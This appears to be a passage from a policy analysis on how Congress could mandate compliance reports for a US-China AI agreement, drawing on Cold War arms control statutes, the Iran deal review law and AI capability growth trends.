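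Bessent described this understanding in three ways in a single television interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a human even when software picks a supply truck's route, while the last would allow a commander to approve an operation and leave every later decision to machines.

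VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so officials writing a compliance report could not establish which of these rules China had accepted. The United States had a similar problem in the 1970s, when it treated its own statement about heavy missiles as a standard for Soviet conduct even though Moscow had openly disagreed with it.

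The White House also has a voluntary accord with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump and the companies' executives signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside audits, according to the Associated Press. No foreign government is a party, so the law on compliance reports does not apply to the accord.

### What members of Congress have proposed

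Many Democrats want a formal agreement. In September, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats announced a similar appeal from the House in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

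A House hearing on 23 September examined whether the United States and China could make a binding and verifiable agreement. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, then wrote to three Chinese AI companies to ask whether they would allow independent inspections, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*. He also asked the Director of National Intelligence to assess how well Chinese leaders understand catastrophic AI risks. A letter from one member has no legal force, and the companies had already ignored an earlier request from him.

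The most ambitious bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses humans across a broad range of tasks and pause work on other advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

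*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to their summary. The summary does not mention any report on whether other countries comply. This gap is surprising because the sponsors would be asking American companies to stop work that foreign companies might continue in secret.

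Other bills would require reports on China's AI, though not on its compliance with an agreement:

- U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6275* (2025), from two Republicans and a Democrat, would have the Secretary of Commerce report every year on China's advanced AI capabilities.
- U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), from the Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Mark Warner, also calls for a report on Chinese AI.
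- A draft from House appropriators would have the State Department assess Chinese progress toward AI that can do research and improve itself, and compare it with American systems, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026).

These proposals suggest that members of both parties would support regular reporting on Chinese AI. Such reports could also make violations easier to notice by giving analysts a baseline of roughly how many chips China has and what its models can do.

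None of the bills is close to becoming law. Any that fail to pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will expire. Sanders plans to reintroduce his then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. If so, his bill may do better. But Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A reporting requirement is a much smaller demand than a ban and would be easier for him to sign.

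### Would the present law cover an AI agreement?

Section 2593a, which requires the annual compliance report, covers "arms control, nonproliferation, and disarmament agreements or commitments". U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) defines arms control to include identifying, verifying, limiting or reducing "armed forces and armaments of all kinds under international agreement".

A written promise to keep humans in charge of military AI would probably qualify under the reporting law, since it would limit how armed forces use their weapons. It would not have to be legally binding, because Congress added political commitments to the law in 1999. An unwritten understanding is a harder case, because the State Department could reasonably say it had no text against which to judge China's conduct.

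The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a better test because it would track AI chips and restrict the training of civilian models. Most people would not call a data centre that runs a chatbot an armament. Supporters of reporting could answer that the law also covers nonproliferation, which the chapter's definition does not mention, and that nonproliferation agreements often regulate civilian technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty puts power reactors under inspection, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the reporting law names, covers parts also used in space rockets.

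The nonproliferation argument is good but might not succeed. It is stronger for a rule that keeps dangerous AI away from other countries or terrorists than for one that stops the United States and China from building it themselves. The argument for the incident channel is weaker still. Like the Helsinki Final Act, which the 1984 report covered, the channel involves a promise to give notice, but the notice would often concern a company's software rather than an army's movements.

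Another section of the same chapter bars the government from limiting American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with new legislation. If an AI agreement counted as arms control, the President might therefore also need the approval of the Senate or of both chambers. An administration that wanted to avoid such a vote would have a strong reason to insist that AI is not an armament, and that position would also let it avoid the compliance report.

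Congress could require these reports by adding one sentence to section 2593a that names AI agreements, as it named the missile regime in 1999. It could specify that the duty to report applies whether or not an agreement concerns armaments. This would leave open the separate question of approval.

The same change should apply to section 2577 of the U.S. Code, which is less well known. It requires the Secretary of State to tell Congress how far each part of an arms control agreement can be verified, and to report any significant loss of the ability to verify it once the agreement is in force. For an AI agreement, such a loss is likely as training methods improve.

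The senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee can also demand an assessment of a proposal presented by either side, so the minority party could get an official view before negotiations end. For the general assessments, the Secretary must assume that the other country could use every method of concealment "not expressly prohibited". A ban on hiding data centres could therefore make an agreement easier for American negotiators to defend to Congress.

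### Four legal vehicles

How Congress could impose a new reporting duty depends mostly on the form of the agreement.

| Vehicle | What it needs | What it can require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on Senate approval of a treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Certifications and reports from the start | The President can avoid it by not making a treaty |
| Review statute | A new law | Delay before the agreement takes effect, then regular certifications | Repeated political fights over one agreement |
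| Defence authorisation clause | A place in the annual defence bill | Reports, briefings and urgent notices | May expire or lose force when the agreement ends |
| Case-Zablocki Act | Already in force | The text of the agreement | No judgment about compliance |

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The President had to report each year on which countries were complying. The Senate also expected at least four briefings a year, because the intelligence agencies had little confidence in their ability to monitor the treaty. If a country committed a violation that threatened American security, the President had to seek an urgent inspection. If the violation lasted more than a year, he had to ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued American membership.

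In December 2010, the Senate approved New START 71 to 26 and required an annual report that either certified Russian compliance or discussed Russia's violations in detail. It also required the President to certify that American satellites and other national technical means could monitor the treaty effectively.

The Senate's 1997 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention are the better model for AI because chemical plants, like data centres, have many civilian uses, which makes verification difficult. Senators expected verification to be poor, so they asked for more frequent information. But the conditions depend on having a treaty, and in the current talks the United States and China have not even agreed on what to call the subject.

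When a President doesn't submit an agreement as a treaty, Congress can pass a law requiring its review. In 2015 the Obama administration treated the nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment that needed no Senate vote. Congress responded with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which passed the Senate by 98 to 1 and the House by 400 to 25. The law stopped the President from lifting sanctions while Congress reviewed the deal. It then required him to decide every 90 days whether he could certify that Iran was fully carrying out the deal. If he could not, Congress could use fast procedures to consider restoring sanctions.

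The law gave Congress leverage because Iran would gain little from the deal unless the President could suspend sanctions. An AI agreement might offer no similar benefit for Congress to hold back during a review, for example if both countries only promised to limit training.

A clause in the annual defence authorisation act is the most practical choice for now. Congress has passed such an act every year for decades, and it used the acts of 2014 and 2017 to require reports and 15-day notices about Russia's breach of the INF Treaty. In November 2026, lawmakers were already considering restrictions on advanced chips for this year's defence bill, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs*. They could add a reporting duty that takes effect as soon as the President concludes any AI agreement, whatever its legal form, so that Congress would not have to write a law in a hurry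 after the signing.

Congress needs the text of an AI agreement before it can judge compliance, and the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send it the texts of international agreements that are not treaties. A 2022 amendment extended the act to non-binding documents that are likely to affect foreign policy significantly, or that the leaders of the foreign affairs committees ask about in writing. The act exempts non-binding documents made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so a military AI understanding might never reach Congress by this route. The State Department also often sends the texts late.

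### A draft mandate in plain words

Congress could combine the best parts of these laws in a mandate along the following lines:

1. The Secretary of State shall report on compliance with every AI agreement or political commitment between the United States and another government, whether or not it concerns weapons.
2. The Director of National Intelligence must agree to the factual account. The Secretary shall consult the Secretaries of Defense, Energy, Commerce and the Treasury, but does not need their agreement.
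3. If the report is 30 days late, the Director shall send Congress the facts and say how confident the agencies are in them. The Secretary shall add findings within another 30 days.
4. Each finding shall state separately how certain officials are, whether the duty is legal or political, and how much the conduct matters for security.
5. Each finding shall say what new evidence would lead officials to lower or withdraw it.
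6. The report shall judge the United States by the same standards and list every complaint from another party, with the American answer.
7. The Secretary shall publish an unclassified version within 15 days. Classified annexes shall contain the intelligence and any dissent among the agencies.
8. Within 60 days of a finding of "probable violation" or stronger, the President shall send Congress a plan for resolving it. No finding shall end or suspend an agreement automatically.

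Treasury Secretary Bessent is the lead American official for relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and his department would have a reason to judge leniently an agreement it had made. Having the State Department write the report would separate negotiating from judging compliance. The present sanctions law combines them by requiring the Treasury to list the people and companies that contributed to a violation. For AI agreements, Congress could give that task to another department.

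Compliance reports should state certainty in numbers as well as words. They could use the standard ranges that American intelligence agencies now have, which the White House lacked in 1984. On that scale, "likely" and "probable" both mean 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Readers could then check over the years whether about two-thirds of the "probable" violations turned out to be real.

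The clause on American conduct would be unusually hard to carry out. The government owns the missiles covered by a missile treaty and can count them, but American AI companies own most of the chips and train the models, so the State Department could not vouch for American compliance without their records. Congress would probably need to pass a domestic law first. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* describes two candidates. A draft from the AI company Anthropic would require developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is stricter. The resulting records could be used for both domestic safety and international reporting.

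Consequences for violations are the weakest part of any reporting mandate. The existing ban on federal contracts would hardly affect a Chinese laboratory. Congress should also drop the exemption for close intelligence partners, since a company in an allied country could host the prohibited work.

Access to American chips would be a stronger incentive, but the United States is already restricting it for other reasons. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips and on renting them remotely. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy with a licence. The United States could offer to relax these limits in return for compliance, as it offered Gorbachev a treaty he wanted, but it cannot punish a violation by withholding chips that China already does without.

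### What a yearly report would miss

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated in 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. Researchers measure length by the time the same task would take a skilled person. If this trend continues, the best systems improve over t months by a factor of:

2^(t/4)

That is three doublings, or an eightfold increase, in one year. But the annual compliance report due on 15 April covers the previous calendar year, so Congress may not read about an event from early January until 15 and a half months later.

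| When Congress learns of the event | Delay | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 15-day notice | half a month | 1.1 times |
| 60-day review | 2 months | 1.4 times |
| Six-monthly briefing, at worst | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Annual report, event on 31 December | 3.5 months | 1.8 times |
| Annual report, event on 1 January | 15.5 months | about 15 times |
| Intelligence director's substitute, event on 1 January | 17.5 months | about 21 times |

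Suppose a government began a prohibited training run in January, when the best systems could complete 16-hour tasks. By the time the annual report came out, the best systems would be able to complete tasks of about 235 hours, or almost six working weeks. This estimate depends heavily on how quickly task length doubles. Over the same delay, it would grow 36-fold if it doubled every three months, but less than fivefold if it doubled every seven months, which was the trend before 2024.

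Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and the trend may slow down. Not every AI rule needs fast reporting. A yearly report is adequate for a duty to register large data centres, because they take long enough to build that Congress would normally see at least one report during construction. It is far too slow for a ceiling on training, which a large site could exceed in hours or months.

Congress should keep the annual report for the full legal analysis and add quick notices for serious events. The 15-day notice in the INF law is a good model, but the period starts when intelligence officials reach a conclusion, not when the violation happens. A reporting deadline would not have helped with the Krasnoyarsk radar, for example, until someone had spotted it.

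Faster notices would also increase the risk of another mistake like the yellow rain finding. A 15-day notice should therefore describe what analysts have seen and how sure they are, and leave the compliance finding for later.

### Would reports win over the sceptics?

The best argument for a mandate is that sceptics would not have to rely on the word of officials who wanted the agreement. They could read a regular report that the intelligence agencies had approved and that had to include every unresolved question by law. Groups that distrust Beijing already ask for similar reports. FDD Action (2025), a lobbying group that takes a hard line on China, endorsed a bill for an annual report on Chinese AI because it wanted Congress and the executive branch to work from the same assessment.

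The Cold War record gives this argument some support, since senators of both parties accepted the finding on Krasnoyarsk. But reports could do little to win over senators such as Malcolm Wallop, whose objections to SALT did not depend on cheating. Reports are most likely to influence people who would accept an AI agreement if they believed somebody was checking compliance.

Critics could object that reports expose intelligence. This danger would be greater for AI than for the Soviet radar, because satellites can find a building but officials may need a human source to learn what its chips are doing. If only 20 people know about a secret project, even a vague reference to "a person with direct knowledge" gives the other government a short list of suspects. Putting the evidence in a classified annex reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a confident public finding with no visible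 evidence also suggests a secret source. Officials should be free to publish a lower grade than the evidence in the annex supports, as long as they tell the committees.

Governments could also exaggerate violations. An American administration that wanted to loosen limits on American companies would have a motive to find Chinese violations, and competition over AI would make that temptation strong. The risk is greatest if there are no international inspectors to contradict the administration's claims.

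### The refusal to certify Iran

The Iran deal shows how a compliance law can help a President who wants to leave an agreement. Trump had promised to abandon the deal, but his administration certified in April and July 2017 that Iran was meeting the deal's conditions. On 13 October he refused to certify this again.

Trump refused to certify because, he said, he could not state that suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. The law required that statement as well as certification that Iran was fully implementing the deal and had not committed an uncorrected material breach. Many people took the refusal to mean that Iran was cheating. In his speech Trump did accuse Iran of "multiple violations", including twice exceeding the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, but he did not base the refusal on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency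 continued to report that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson acknowledged that it was in technical compliance.

The refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions through the fast procedure, but Congress chose not to. Trump withdrew from the deal anyway on 8 May 2018. Iran began openly exceeding the limits on enriched uranium the following year.

The law required Trump every 90 days to endorse a deal he disliked, which gave him repeated occasions to leave it. He could have abandoned a political commitment without the law, so it did not cause the withdrawal. The law also mixed a question of fact with a question of policy, so a judgment that the deal was bad could look like a finding about Iran's conduct.

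The episode also supports mandatory reporting. Because the administration had twice certified Iranian compliance and international inspectors had published their own results, Trump could not easily justify his refusal to certify again by claiming a major violation. He had to rely on the proportionality clause instead, and anyone who read the law could see that this was a different claim. Without those records, it would have been easier to exaggerate the heavy water problem.

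In an AI mandate, Congress should therefore ask officials only whether each party is complying. If it also wants the President's opinion on whether the agreement is still worth keeping, it should ask for that in a separate, less frequent document. The draft mandate above would not require the President to certify anything, so silence or a late report could not trigger a vote on the agreement's future.

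Congress could also require notice before a withdrawal, but this may have little effect. In December 2019, Congress required the Secretaries of State and Defense to notify it at least 120 days before the United States gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. They had to state that leaving was in the country's interest and that they had consulted the other members. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting 120 days, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement unconstitutionally restricted the President's power over treaties.
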